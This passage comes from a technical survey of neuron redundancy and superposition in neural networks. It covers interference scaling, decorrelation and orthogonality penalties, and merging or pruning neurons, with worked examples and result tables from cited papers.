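Row $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. In an example with three features, two dimensions and $b=0$, the directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is present, $x=(1,0,0)$ and $Wh=(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the model recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are present together, the model returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ instead of $(1,1,0)$. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features, provided the features rarely occur together.

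A third dimension would remove the error. Superposition is worth its errors only when there are fewer dimensions than features, so it suggests scarce capacity, whereas duplicate neurons suggest spare capacity.

The cost of crowding falls as the model widens. Among $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt m$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. The squared error from interference is therefore about $1/m$. Liu and colleagues found this rate in their small model whenever it represented nearly all the features and a few common features did not dominate. When the model ignored the rarer features instead, the loss depended on how often those features occurred.

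Changing the weight decay moved the model between the two cases. With strong decay it represented about as many features as it had dimensions, while weak or negative decay let it represent nearly all of them and lowered the loss at the same width. In small classifiers, by contrast, weight decay often lowered the test error and moved neurons closer together. The difference makes sense because Liu and colleagues drew new data at every step, so there was no overfitting for weight decay to prevent.

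### Superposition and scaling with width

Liu and colleagues then studied four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the language model head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. This matrix represents more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model dimension. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$, so doubling the dimension cuts that part to about 53% of its previous value.

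The match is suggestive, but averaging can produce nearly the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, and the loss also falls as $1/m$. They argue that this explanation fits overparameterised networks better than language models. That is reasonable, but the exponent alone does not show whether capacity is scarce or redundant. These language models also became deeper as they became wider. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that measurements of the head do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network, and proposes testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width.

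The dimensions in this work are those of the vector passed between layers. Researchers disagree about a separate question, which is how much the neurons in feed-forward layers carry overlapping features. Shilov and colleagues cite a proposal by Cammarata (2026) that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings actually respond to related patterns.

### Overlap and redundancy in one layer

A layer can have redundant neurons even when its features overlap. If two neurons represent each of the two dimensions in the three-feature example, the layer has four neurons, but its three features still overlap in two dimensions. The copies waste capacity here, because four neurons that weren't copies could have kept all three features separate.

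Diffused redundancy does not require copies of neurons, however. Suppose a layer of 2,048 neurons represents a very large number of features, each as a random direction that involves every neuron. The typical overlap between two features is $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.022$. A random 20% of the neurons still carries every feature, but the typical overlap rises to about 0.049. A probe trained on that subset would lose little accuracy on an easy task and more on a task that depends on many fine distinctions. A layer can therefore show diffused redundancy even if it needs every neuron to represent its full set of features.

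Nanda and colleagues ran a test that bears on this account, replacing the random subsets of neurons with the same number of random mixtures of all the neurons. If features pointed in random directions, the mixtures should have worked as well as the subsets, but they did considerably worse. The neurons in those classifiers must carry some structure that random mixing obscures, perhaps because some features depend on only a few neurons.

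Some features may also take up more of a layer's neurons than others. Shilov and colleagues speculate that reserving a small group of neurons for one function is useful when the function is common and needs precise answers, as with closing a bracket. Rarer features would then have to share neurons. They did not test this, and their method finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones.

### Removing features together

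Researchers often study features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied one to Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. He removed features from layer 5 one, two or three at a time and measured the effect on features in layer 17. On average, removing two together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times. Across eight sets of three, 94.1% of the measured effects were smaller than the sum, and 0.14% were larger.

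Kendiukhov reads this as massive redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no mechanism that needs several features at once. Neither conclusion follows easily. Suppose that features A and B are both present, with value 1, and the output is also 1:

| Output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\max(A,B)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Larger |
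| Each adds half: $(A+B)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Equal |
| Both are needed: $A\times B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Half |

Deleting spare copies together has a larger effect than the sum of deleting each one separately, because the damage appears only once the last copy is gone. The six "an" neurons behaved this way. Deleting the ones in layers 5 and 14 separately raised the divergence by at most 0.01 each, but deleting both raised it by 0.59. When the joint effect is smaller than the sum, features that work only together, or an effect with a ceiling, are a better explanation than spare copies. A ceiling would also explain why the one set that combined features from different biological pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average for sets from a single pathway.

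Even clear redundancy among features would be weak evidence of redundancy among neurons. A feature is a direction that can involve many neurons, so two features can have the same downstream effect even when no two neurons are alike. Conversely, exact copies of a neuron always have the same activation, so a sparse autoencoder can capture them all with a single feature. The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several similar ones without any change to the model.

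## Experiments that push neurons apart

Measurements of trained networks can show that redundancy and accuracy go together, but not whether one affects the other. To test this more directly, researchers add a penalty for similarity to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda P .$$

Here $P$ grows as the neurons in a layer become more alike, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If redundancy harms generalisation, training with the penalty should lower test error. A lower error supports that claim only if the neurons became less alike and the improvement did not come from something else the penalty changed, such as the size of the weights or the ease of training.

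### Penalising covariance

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, started from a correlation. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, both dropout and additional training data reduced the generalisation gap, and both also reduced the covariance between hidden neurons. To find out whether the link was causal, they penalised the covariance itself. For a batch of $N$ examples, with $h_i^n$ the output of neuron $i$ on example $n$ and $\mu_i$ its average, their DeCov penalty is

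$$P=\frac12\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2,\qquad C_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_n(h_i^n-\mu_i)(h_j^n-\mu_j).$$

With only two neurons, the penalty is $C_{12}^2$, the square of their covariance. Suppose the first neuron outputs 0, 0, 2 and 2 on four examples, and the second outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Both average 1, their covariance is 0.5 and their correlation is 0.71, so the penalty is 0.25. Its gradient with respect to the first neuron's outputs is −0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25. A gradient descent step of size 1 on only those outputs changes them to 0.25, 0, 2 and 1.75. The first neuron now responds a little more where the second is lowest and a little less where the second is highest. The correlation falls to 0.6 and the penalty to 0.14.

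Halving both neurons' original outputs would lower the penalty much further, to 0.016, without changing their correlation. Doubling the next layer's weights on these neurons would then keep the network's function the same. DeCov can therefore fall a long way without the neurons becoming any less redundant.

Cogswell and colleagues applied DeCov to one late layer of several image classifiers. The ImageNet column shows validation accuracy for Network in Network, a fully convolutional design.

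| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.2% | 24.8 | 38.5% | 58.7% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 21.7 | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| DeCov | 79.7% | 9.1 | 40.3% | 58.9% |
| Both | 79.8% | 8.0 | 45.1% | 59.1% |

DeCov did better than dropout on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet all four results were within half a point of each other. Most of the 15.7-point reduction in the CIFAR-10 gap between training and test accuracy came from a fall in training accuracy, from 100% to 88.8%. Accuracy on new images rose by only 4.5 points.

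The clearest case for decorrelation is a task that Cogswell and colleagues designed so that decorrelation should help. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network has to name both. In the training images, a left digit below five never appears with a right digit below five. The test images don't follow this rule, so a network that uses one digit to guess the other will make mistakes. DeCov raised accuracy on the right digit from 96.8% to 98.0%, compared with 97.4% for dropout. This suggests that decorrelating neurons can help when the training data contain a correlation that new data lack.

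### Penalising similar weights

OrthoReg compares the neurons' weights, which is cheaper than comparing their outputs. Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, argued that penalties should leave opposite weight vectors alone, and used

$$P=\sum_{i\ne j}\log\big(1+e^{10(\cos(w_i,w_j)-1)}\big).$$

The penalty acts almost entirely on near-duplicates, because its derivative with respect to the cosine between two vectors is 5 when they are parallel, 0.067 at 60 degrees and 0.0005 at a right angle. It reduced the error of a fully connected MNIST network from 1.74% to 1.45%. A version that also penalised opposite vectors helped less.

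OrthoReg helped less when other regularisation was present. In a small convolutional MNIST network, it lowered the error from 0.92% to 0.75% without dropout, but only from 0.70% to 0.66% with it. In a Wide-ResNet that already used dropout, weight decay and batch normalisation, the error fell from 3.89% to 3.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85% to 18.56% on CIFAR-100, which is 20 and 29 fewer misclassified images out of 10,000 in each test set.

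Stricter penalties push the weight vectors towards exact orthogonality. If $W$ has one column of input weights per neuron, a common penalty is the size of $W^\top W-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. SRIP, one of the best-known versions, measures this size with the spectral norm (the largest singular value). The penalty is zero only if all the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Two perpendicular vectors of length 2 incur a SRIP penalty of 3, so the method constrains the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. The penalty cannot reach zero in a layer with more neurons than inputs.

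Hyperspherical energy ignores length. It treats the weight vectors, scaled to length 1, as electrons that repel one another on a sphere:

$$P=\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|^2}=\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{2\,(1-\cos(w_i,w_j))} .$$

A perpendicular pair contributes 0.5 and a pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 50. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy*, point out that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, which leaves the penalty with small gradients. Their compressed version first projects the weights onto about 30 dimensions, where the angles vary more, and computes the energy there. The networks in their comparison all used weight decay and batch normalisation:

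| Penalty | Plain 9-layer network, CIFAR-100 error | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 error | ResNet-50, ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.03% | 22.87% | 25.30% |
| Orthogonality | 27.01% | 22.36% | 25.19% |
| SRIP | 25.80% | 22.08% | 24.91% |
| Hyperspherical energy | 26.75% | 22.19% | 25.02% |
| Compressed, random projection | 24.39% | 21.82% | 24.51% |

Every penalty helped in every network, but the largest gain fell from 3.6 points in the plain network to 0.8 on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues also measured the energy during training. It started low, rose steeply as the network began to fit the data, and ended lowest with the compressed penalty, so in this experiment the penalty did reduce the quantity it was meant to reduce.

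### Taking the labels into account

Zhang, Hou and colleagues turned their label-based measure, the information that neurons share overall minus the information they share within each class $Y$, into a penalty:

$$P=I(h_1;\dots;h_m)-I(h_1;\dots;h_m\mid Y).$$

Two auxiliary networks estimate the two terms during training. The penalty raised test accuracy from 74.0% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.6% to 44.0% on CIFAR-100, slightly above dropout's 75.5% and 43.6%. Accuracy was 73.6% and 38.1% with the first term alone, which only encourages neurons to be independent, and 73.6% and 37.9% with DeCov.

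These results seem to count against diversity itself, because the benefit appeared only with a term that favours similarity within classes, but the comparison was uneven. Zhang, Hou and colleagues took the strengths of the two rival penalties from earlier papers but tried several strengths for their own, with test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranging from 74.3% to 76.7%. They also applied DeCov to a pooling layer, whereas Cogswell and colleagues had gained 4.5 points on the same architecture by applying it to the fully connected layer.

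As a check, they measured the average correlation between neurons over all the data minus the average within classes. This gap fell, but that does not show whether the neurons became more different. The two neurons in the earlier dog and cat example have a correlation of 0.83 overall and zero within each class, so their gap is 0.83. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.83 both overall and within classes have a gap of zero, yet they are just as similar overall.

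### Beside ordinary regularisation

A new penalty can look more effective than it is if the baseline lacks the regularisation that practitioners already use. In *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting*, Dean and Sarkar (2024) retested DeCov and OrthoReg on residual networks with and without weight decay. They used STL-10, a collection of photos in ten classes, and averaged test accuracy over 12 random subsets of the training images, with the same subsets for every method.

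| Network and data | No penalty | DeCov | OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 60.7% | 59.5% |
| The same, with weight decay | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-34 with a 64-neuron last layer, CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 42.1% | 42.3% |
| The same, with weight decay | 51.7% | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 63.2% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| The same, with weight decay | 64.0% | 66.4% | 64.2% |

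On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone raised accuracy by 6.7 and 8.7 points, and adding either penalty raised it by at most another 0.6 points. DeCov's gain of 2.4 points on STL-10 is larger but less certain, because accuracy there varied by several points between subsets.

Dean and Sarkar's method penalises covariance within classes, among other things. With weight decay, the method worked better when it penalised only negative covariances than when it penalised both signs. OrthoReg is based on the opposite idea, that negative correlations are useful. The two methods act on different quantities, so both ideas could be right, but together they give little support to any general rule about which kind of similarity is harmful.

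In *Self-Orthogonality Module*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of orthogonality penalties from that of the methods usually used with them. A Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation reached 96.3% accuracy. Adding either of two orthogonality penalties, SRIP or OrthoReg, gave 96.2%. They also found that the angles between filters in 23 pretrained networks clustered around 90 degrees without any penalty.

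That second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a histogram of all the angles in a wide layer, like an average correlation, would barely show duplicates even if every filter had one. The finding does suggest that a penalty on the typical pair of filters would have little effect.

Orthogonality did make training more stable. Zhang, Ma and colleagues built their own penalty, which estimates angles from the neurons' outputs, and tested it on PointNet, a network that recognises three-dimensional objects. At ten times the usual learning rate, training failed without any regularisation, with an accuracy of 4.1%, and also failed with SRIP. Their penalty raised accuracy to 77.0%, but the conventional combination of weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation reached 81.8% without it at the same learning rate.

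### What else the penalties change

In Cogswell and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, decorrelation alone cannot explain the change in predictions. The 64 penalised neurons have no activation function, so the network multiplies their outputs directly by a matrix $V$ to get the class scores. For any rotation $Q$, replacing the outputs $h$ with $Qh$ and $V$ with $VQ^\top$ changes neither the scores nor the total squared size of the weights. Principal component analysis finds a rotation that makes the neurons exactly uncorrelated, so the network can compute every function in its range with no covariance between these neurons.

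The more likely cause is a side effect of computing the penalty on small batches. Even if two neurons are independent, with variances $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$, chance correlations in a batch of $N$ examples make $C_{ij}^2$ average about $s_i^2s_j^2/N$. Training can reduce this part of the penalty by making the neurons vary less, which limits how confidently the network can separate the classes. This would fit the fall in training accuracy. Cogswell and colleagues considered whether DeCov was just another penalty on the weights, and found that even well-tuned weight decay reached only 75.3%. Their test does not rule out an effect through the size of the outputs.

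Penalties that push neurons apart may also help by making optimisation easier. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a plain 15-layer network did not converge without a penalty, but reached an error of 26.9% with hyperspherical energy. The compressed penalty also helped narrow networks more than wide ones, which fits this explanation. In the narrowest version of the nine-layer network, with 16 to 64 filters per layer, it cut the error from 47.7% to 34.7%. In a version 20 times as wide, the error fell only from 23.8% to 20.6%. If the penalty worked mainly by removing harmful surplus neurons, wide networks should have gained the most. In a narrow network, duplicate neurons may take up capacity that the network needs, or the penalty may simply help it train.

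Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment without a penalty. They froze the random initial weights of each layer and trained only a rotation of the whole set, so the angles between neurons never changed. These networks could not condense, yet they had lower test errors than normally trained ones and did about as well as those trained with hyperspherical energy. Condensation is therefore not necessary for good generalisation. The method also fixes the length of every weight vector and gives the network fewer ways to fit the data, so it does not isolate the effect of diversity either.

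### Orthogonalised updates in language models

All the experiments above used classifiers of images or three-dimensional objects. The closest counterpart in current language models is the Muon optimiser described earlier. Suppose two neurons have the gradients $(1, 0.01)$ and $(1, -0.01)$, which point about one degree apart. The matrix of these gradients has singular values of about 1.414 and 0.014. Muon makes the singular values equal, so the two updates become proportional to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are perpendicular. The component in which the gradients differ now makes up half of each update's squared length, compared with about 0.01% under ordinary gradient descent.

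Muon should therefore tend to separate near-copies, although exact copies with equal gradients would still move together. This argument covers only single steps, and perpendicular updates do not guarantee perpendicular weights after thousands of steps. Feed-forward layers usually have more neurons than inputs, so their neurons' updates cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

Dewulf and colleagues measured dead neurons, so their results do not show whether the active ones became less alike. Syre, the earlier method for separating identical neurons, also showed little sign of a general benefit in ordinary supervised training.

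### The feature-diversity trap

Low diversity can clearly harm the start of training. In *Trap of Feature Diversity in the Learning of MLPs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with nine layers. At first the training loss hardly fell, while the layers' outputs for images of different classes grew more alike. By the end of this phase, the networks recognised only one or two classes better than chance. On difficult tasks, the phase could last indefinitely.

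"Feature diversity" here means differences between examples, not between neurons. The two are related. If the input weights of every neuron in a ReLU layer are positive multiples $c_k$ of one vector $u$, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\,(c_1,\dots,c_m),$$

which points in the same direction for every example that activates the layer. A layer of duplicates thus has no feature diversity. But the reverse does not hold. If every neuron outputs 10 plus a small variation of its own, the output vectors for different examples are almost parallel, even though the neurons may be completely uncorrelated.

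Liu, Wang and colleagues traced the trap to weight changes that were about ten times stronger along one shared direction than along any other. In their analysis, training creates a feedback loop by pulling the outputs towards the weights' shared direction and the weights towards the average output. The proof assumes that the outputs already lean slightly in a common direction. The loop breaks once the network has fitted the first one or two classes, because the remaining classes then dominate the gradient and pull in different directions. The trap resembles the first plateau of networks with small initial weights, where a single direction also governs early growth.

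Batch normalisation, momentum, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay all made the trap less severe. This is not simply an argument for diverse neurons, because batch normalisation does not itself change the correlations between neurons. It subtracts each neuron's average output, which makes the outputs for different examples less alike but leaves exact copies identical.

### Why both kinds of result can hold

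Weight decay can prolong the trap, but on CIFAR-100 it improved accuracy far more than the diversity penalties did. In the small networks described earlier, weight decay and dropout made neurons more alike while performance on new data improved.

Timing explains part of this. Before a network has learned useful features, neurons that point the same way give training too few directions for reducing the error. After that, more duplicates need not hinder training. In the 200-neuron weight-decay experiment, the neurons gathered into groups only long after the network had fitted its data. Dean and Sarkar switched on their penalties only after ten epochs, so their small gains are weak evidence about the early phase, when pushing neurons apart may matter most.

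Diversity penalties and condensation can both restrain overfitting. Condensation leaves the network with fewer distinct neurons, while DeCov and the label-based penalty stopped the CIFAR-10 networks they were tested on from fitting all the training images. Since a network that overfits may improve under either constraint, an improvement from a diversity penalty does not prove that copied neurons were hurting the network, nor does an improvement from dropout prove that they were helping.

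Cogswell and colleagues found that dropout reduces the covariance between neurons in AlexNet, whereas Zhang and Xu found that it aligns neurons' weights in small networks. They may disagree because they measured different things. Covariance can fall when outputs shrink, even if the neurons become more strongly correlated, so both findings could hold in the same network. The networks and tasks also differed greatly, and a network that must distinguish a thousand classes benefits more from having different neurons than one fitting a simple curve.

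## Experiments that remove or merge neurons

Researchers penalise similarity between neurons to test whether redundant neurons do harm, and remove neurons to test whether the network needs them. The result of removal depends heavily on whether the remaining weights can be adjusted afterwards, because the rest of the layer, once adjusted, can often replace a neuron whose deletion would otherwise do great damage.

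### Deleting, merging and refitting

Deleting a neuron removes its contribution and leaves every other weight unchanged. Merging adds the deleted neuron's output weights to those of one similar neuron. Refitting recalculates the output weights of all the remaining neurons to reproduce as much of the lost contribution as possible.

Suppose two neurons have uncorrelated outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a third has output $h_1+h_2$ and output weight $a$. Deleting the third loses $a(h_1+h_2)$. Merging it into the first recovers $ah_1$ but still loses $ah_2$. Refitting the remaining output weights adds $a$ to both and loses nothing.

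*CORP* (2026), a pruning method, does the refit with a single formula. It predicts the outputs of the pruned neurons, $h_P$, from those of the kept neurons, $h_S$, as $Bh_S+c$. If $C$ holds the covariances between neurons on a sample of data, then

$$B=C_{PS}(C_{SS}+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad W_S^{\text{new}}=W_S+W_PB ,$$

where $W_S$ and $W_P$ are the output weights of the two sets and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $B$ from becoming too large. The constant $c$ goes into the next layer's bias. This requires example inputs but no labels, whereas merging requires only the weights.

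Adjusting a single number, the output bias, can be enough to restore a network's accuracy after neurons are removed. Mele and colleagues trained a classifier whose 30 hidden neurons split into two types of 15. Either type could separate the two classes alone, but removing the other shifted the output so far that accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. Readjusting the output bias fixed this. With the bias readjusted, the choice of which neurons to keep mattered most when they kept half or fewer. When they kept 22 of the 30, a random subset did as well as a carefully chosen one.

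### The error from merging two neurons

Suppose two ReLU neurons have input weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, about 6 degrees apart, and output weights 3 and 2. For the input $(3,1)$ they contribute $3\times3+2\times3.1=15.2$. Deleting the second neuron leaves 9. Merging it into the first by adding their output weights gives $5\times3=15$, an error of 0.2.

If the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the mean squared error is 2.02 for deletion and 0.020 for merging. Refitting the remaining neuron's output weight would hardly improve on merging, since the best weight is 5.0002 and merging gives 5.

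Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a general limit on this error. Merging neuron $j$ into neuron $i$ changes the output by $a_j$ times the difference between the two neurons' outputs. The slope of ReLU is never more than 1, so that difference is at most $|(w_i-w_j)\cdot x|$, and

$$\mathbb E\big[(\text{change in output})^2\big]\le a_j^2\,\|w_i-w_j\|^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2 .$$

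In the example, the limit is $4\times0.01\times2=0.08$, four times the actual error. If the output weights were 51 and −49, merging the second neuron would make the squared error 600 times as large, although the cosine similarity would still be 0.995. Cosine similarity alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a merge is safe.

### Merging in trained networks

Srinivas and Babu scored each pair of neurons by $a_j^2\|w_i-w_j\|^2$ and repeatedly merged the pair with the lowest score. (For ReLU, they first scaled the input weights to a common length and compensated in the output weights.) On MNIST, they started with a convolutional network that had 99.06% accuracy and shrank a 500-neuron layer that contained 99% of its weights. They did not retrain the network after removing neurons.

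| Neurons removed | Merging | Deleting those with the smallest weights | Deleting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.09% | 99.05% | 98.63% |
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

Even without merging, the network could lose 300 neurons with little damage, so merging made a large difference only when many more were removed. Merging worked less well on ImageNet. Merging away 700 of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet, lowered accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.7%, but merging away 2,800 lowered it to 48.2%.

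Merging also helps when neurons cannot be merged exactly. In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) studied networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that runs from 0 to 1. They grouped neurons with similar weights, averaged each group's outputs on sample inputs, and fitted one new neuron to the average. Under strong compression, this kept accuracy much higher than deletion did on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, again without retraining. Random noise worked as input for fitting the new neurons, but not for deciding which neurons to group.

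A classifier can still work after neurons that are not very similar are merged, so merging experiments alone don't show how many near-duplicates a layer contains. *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks* (RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller, 2017) counted near-duplicates in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 by linking any two first-layer neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and counting the resulting groups.

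| Neurons in the layer | Groups without dropout | Groups with a dropout rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 500 | 277 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 368 |

Going from 500 neurons to 1,000 added only 79 groups. With 3,072 inputs per neuron, chance cannot produce similarities this high. But the counting rule probably exaggerates the trend, because it also groups neurons that are linked only through other neurons. Two neurons that each have a similarity of 0.9 to a third may have a similarity as low as 0.62 to each other, and a wider layer has more neurons that can link such pairs. Dropout slightly reduced the number of duplicates, whereas Zhang and Xu found that it made neurons condense in small tanh networks.

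RoyChowdhury and colleagues also followed a 500-neuron layer during training. Groups of similar neurons appeared when the loss first dropped sharply, and the neurons then gradually became more distinct, much as saddle-to-saddle theory predicts. In convolutional networks, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones. Accordingly, merging similar neurons worked better than deleting those with the smallest weights in fully connected networks, but no better in convolutional ones.

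A merging method can also create the copies that it removes. *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) first maps similar weight values to shared ones, which increases the number of identical neurons, and then merges those neurons. The share of neurons that such a method removes therefore does not measure how many duplicates training produced.

### Shrinking condensed networks

Chen and Xu (2024), in *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, alternated between merging neurons and training the network further. They reasoned that if a wide network ends up near a critical point inherited from a narrower one, as the embedding principle allows, merging its condensed neurons should recover the narrower network.

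Their first network predicts chemical changes in a simulated flame. They started it from very small weights, which should encourage condensation. The standard deviation in the first layer was about 0.0006, compared with 0.29 under the He scheme. Merging neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.9 cut the first layer from 3,200 neurons to 2,205, and a second round with a threshold of 0.8 cut it to 1,105. After they also merged neurons in the second layer, the network had 42% of its original parameters, and its simulation of a turbulent flame was almost identical to the original network's.

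The validation loss fell from 0.0228 to 0.0143, probably because of the extra training rather than the merging. The original network had trained for 5,000 steps and the final one for 20,000 in total. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so many of the merged neurons were far from duplicates, and the training between merges could repair the damage.

They then shrank MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10:

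| Parameters left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88.2% |
| 51% | 88.0% |
| 41% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 83.9% |
| 12% | 83.2% |

These figures are weaker evidence of duplicate filters than they seem. Chen and Xu compared filters with only nine weights each and began with a similarity threshold of 0.88. In a layer of 960 such filters with random weights, about three in ten would have a partner that similar by chance. Each filter is also applied to its own input channel, so two filters with identical weights can produce different outputs. Merging them is therefore only approximate, and again the network trained further after each round. The experiment does show that the network had far more parameters than it needed for this accuracy.

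### Redundancy in combinations of weights

Merging and pruning work on neurons or single weights, but redundancy can also lie in combinations of weights. If two neurons are duplicates, for example, the network's output depends on the sum of their output weights but not on the difference, even though neither weight is redundant by itself.

Matveev and colleagues count the combinations that matter. For a trained network with weights $\theta_*$, they measure how much a different setting $\theta$ changes the outputs on $n$ examples:

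$$L_{\text{beh}}(\theta)=\frac1{2n}\sum_i\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\theta_*}(x_i)\|^2 .$$

The eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of this function's Hessian at $\theta_*$, ordered from the largest eigenvalue down, are the ranked directions from their MNIST experiment. Starting from reference weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, Matveev and colleagues restore the trained values along the first $k$ only:

$$\theta_k=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_{j=1}^k\big(v_j\cdot(\theta_*-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,v_j .$$

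The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest $k$ at which the network with weights $\theta_k$ reaches a chosen level of performance.

In the experiment with a ten-neuron teacher described earlier, Matveev and colleagues found that the rank grew much more slowly once the student was wider than its teacher. They had fixed the change in slope at ten neurons. When they estimated its position from the data instead, they got 9.5 neurons, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

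They then pruned the same students without retraining, by deleting the smallest weights, the weights with the least estimated effect on the outputs (Optimal Brain Damage), or whole neurons one at a time. With all three methods, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow as students became wider than their teacher. Matveev and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is spread over combinations of many weights and cannot be found by examining weights or neurons individually.

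However, ordinary duplicates could produce the same gap. A student with two copies of a teacher neuron, each with half its output weight, needs no more combinations than a student with one copy. But deleting either copy without compensating for it removes half of the neuron's contribution, so pruning has to keep both.

A second version of the experiment, in which Matveev and colleagues refitted the output weights by least squares after every deletion, supports this explanation. The number of parameters left after deleting whole neurons stopped growing with the student's width and came close to the number left after pruning the teacher itself. With the two methods that delete single weights, the number still grew noticeably. Much of the redundancy in these students was therefore in neurons that the others could replace. Considering combinations of weights still allowed a further reduction.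 When Matveev and colleagues also took into account how far the trained weights lie from the reference along each direction, the rank roughly halved, and none of the refitted networks had that few parameters.

The rank does not directly give a smaller network, because each direction involves every weight. Storing 100 directions for the widest student, which has 430 parameters, would take 43,000 numbers. The rank also depends on the scale of the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can have different ranks.

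The rank also depends on the required accuracy. Under strict tolerances, it kept growing beyond the teacher's width, because many weak directions began to count. Mele and colleagues found a similar effect when they selected neurons by how well those neurons preserved a layer's patterns of activity. For a student made of exact copies of two teacher neurons, their method selected one copy of each. In a trained student, whose copies still differed slightly, it needed four neurons to represent both teacher neurons equally, and for a five-neuron teacher it needed 15.

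On MNIST, where the rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, all three pruning methods kept more parameters than the rank. Matveev and colleagues did not repeat the refit on MNIST because the least-squares formula does not apply to the classification loss they used. It is therefore unknown how much of the excess comes from replaceable neurons.

### Why not train a narrow network?

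Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, pointed out that successful pruning may only mean that the original network was too large, and that using fewer hidden neurons from the start might offer a similar trade-off between size and accuracy. If so, training a wide network first looks wasteful. Testing this requires training a network of the pruned size from random weights.

Chen and Xu made that comparison on the task of predicting a two-dimensional turbulent flame. They trained a network with the same dimensions as their reduced one from scratch, and it failed to converge. They report using the same training settings but don't report whether it got as many steps in total as the reduced network, so the failure is weak evidence that the task needs a wide network at first.

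The best-known argument for starting large is Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, returned the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. The sparse networks did about as well as the full ones, but did worse if the surviving weights got new random values. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large network contains many possible subnetworks, so at least one is likely to have initial weights that happen to train well. Brutzkus and Globerson's extra filters helped similarly, by making it more likely that some filter starts near each useful direction. But the lottery-ticket experiments removed individual weights, so the result may not hold for whole neurons.

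In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), Liu, Sun and colleagues found that pruned convolutional classifiers often do not need the weights they inherit from the larger network. When pruning removed whole filters, training the smaller architecture from scratch matched or beat pruning and fine-tuning. When it removed individual weights, training from scratch was less likely to match fine-tuning.

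### Neurons in language models

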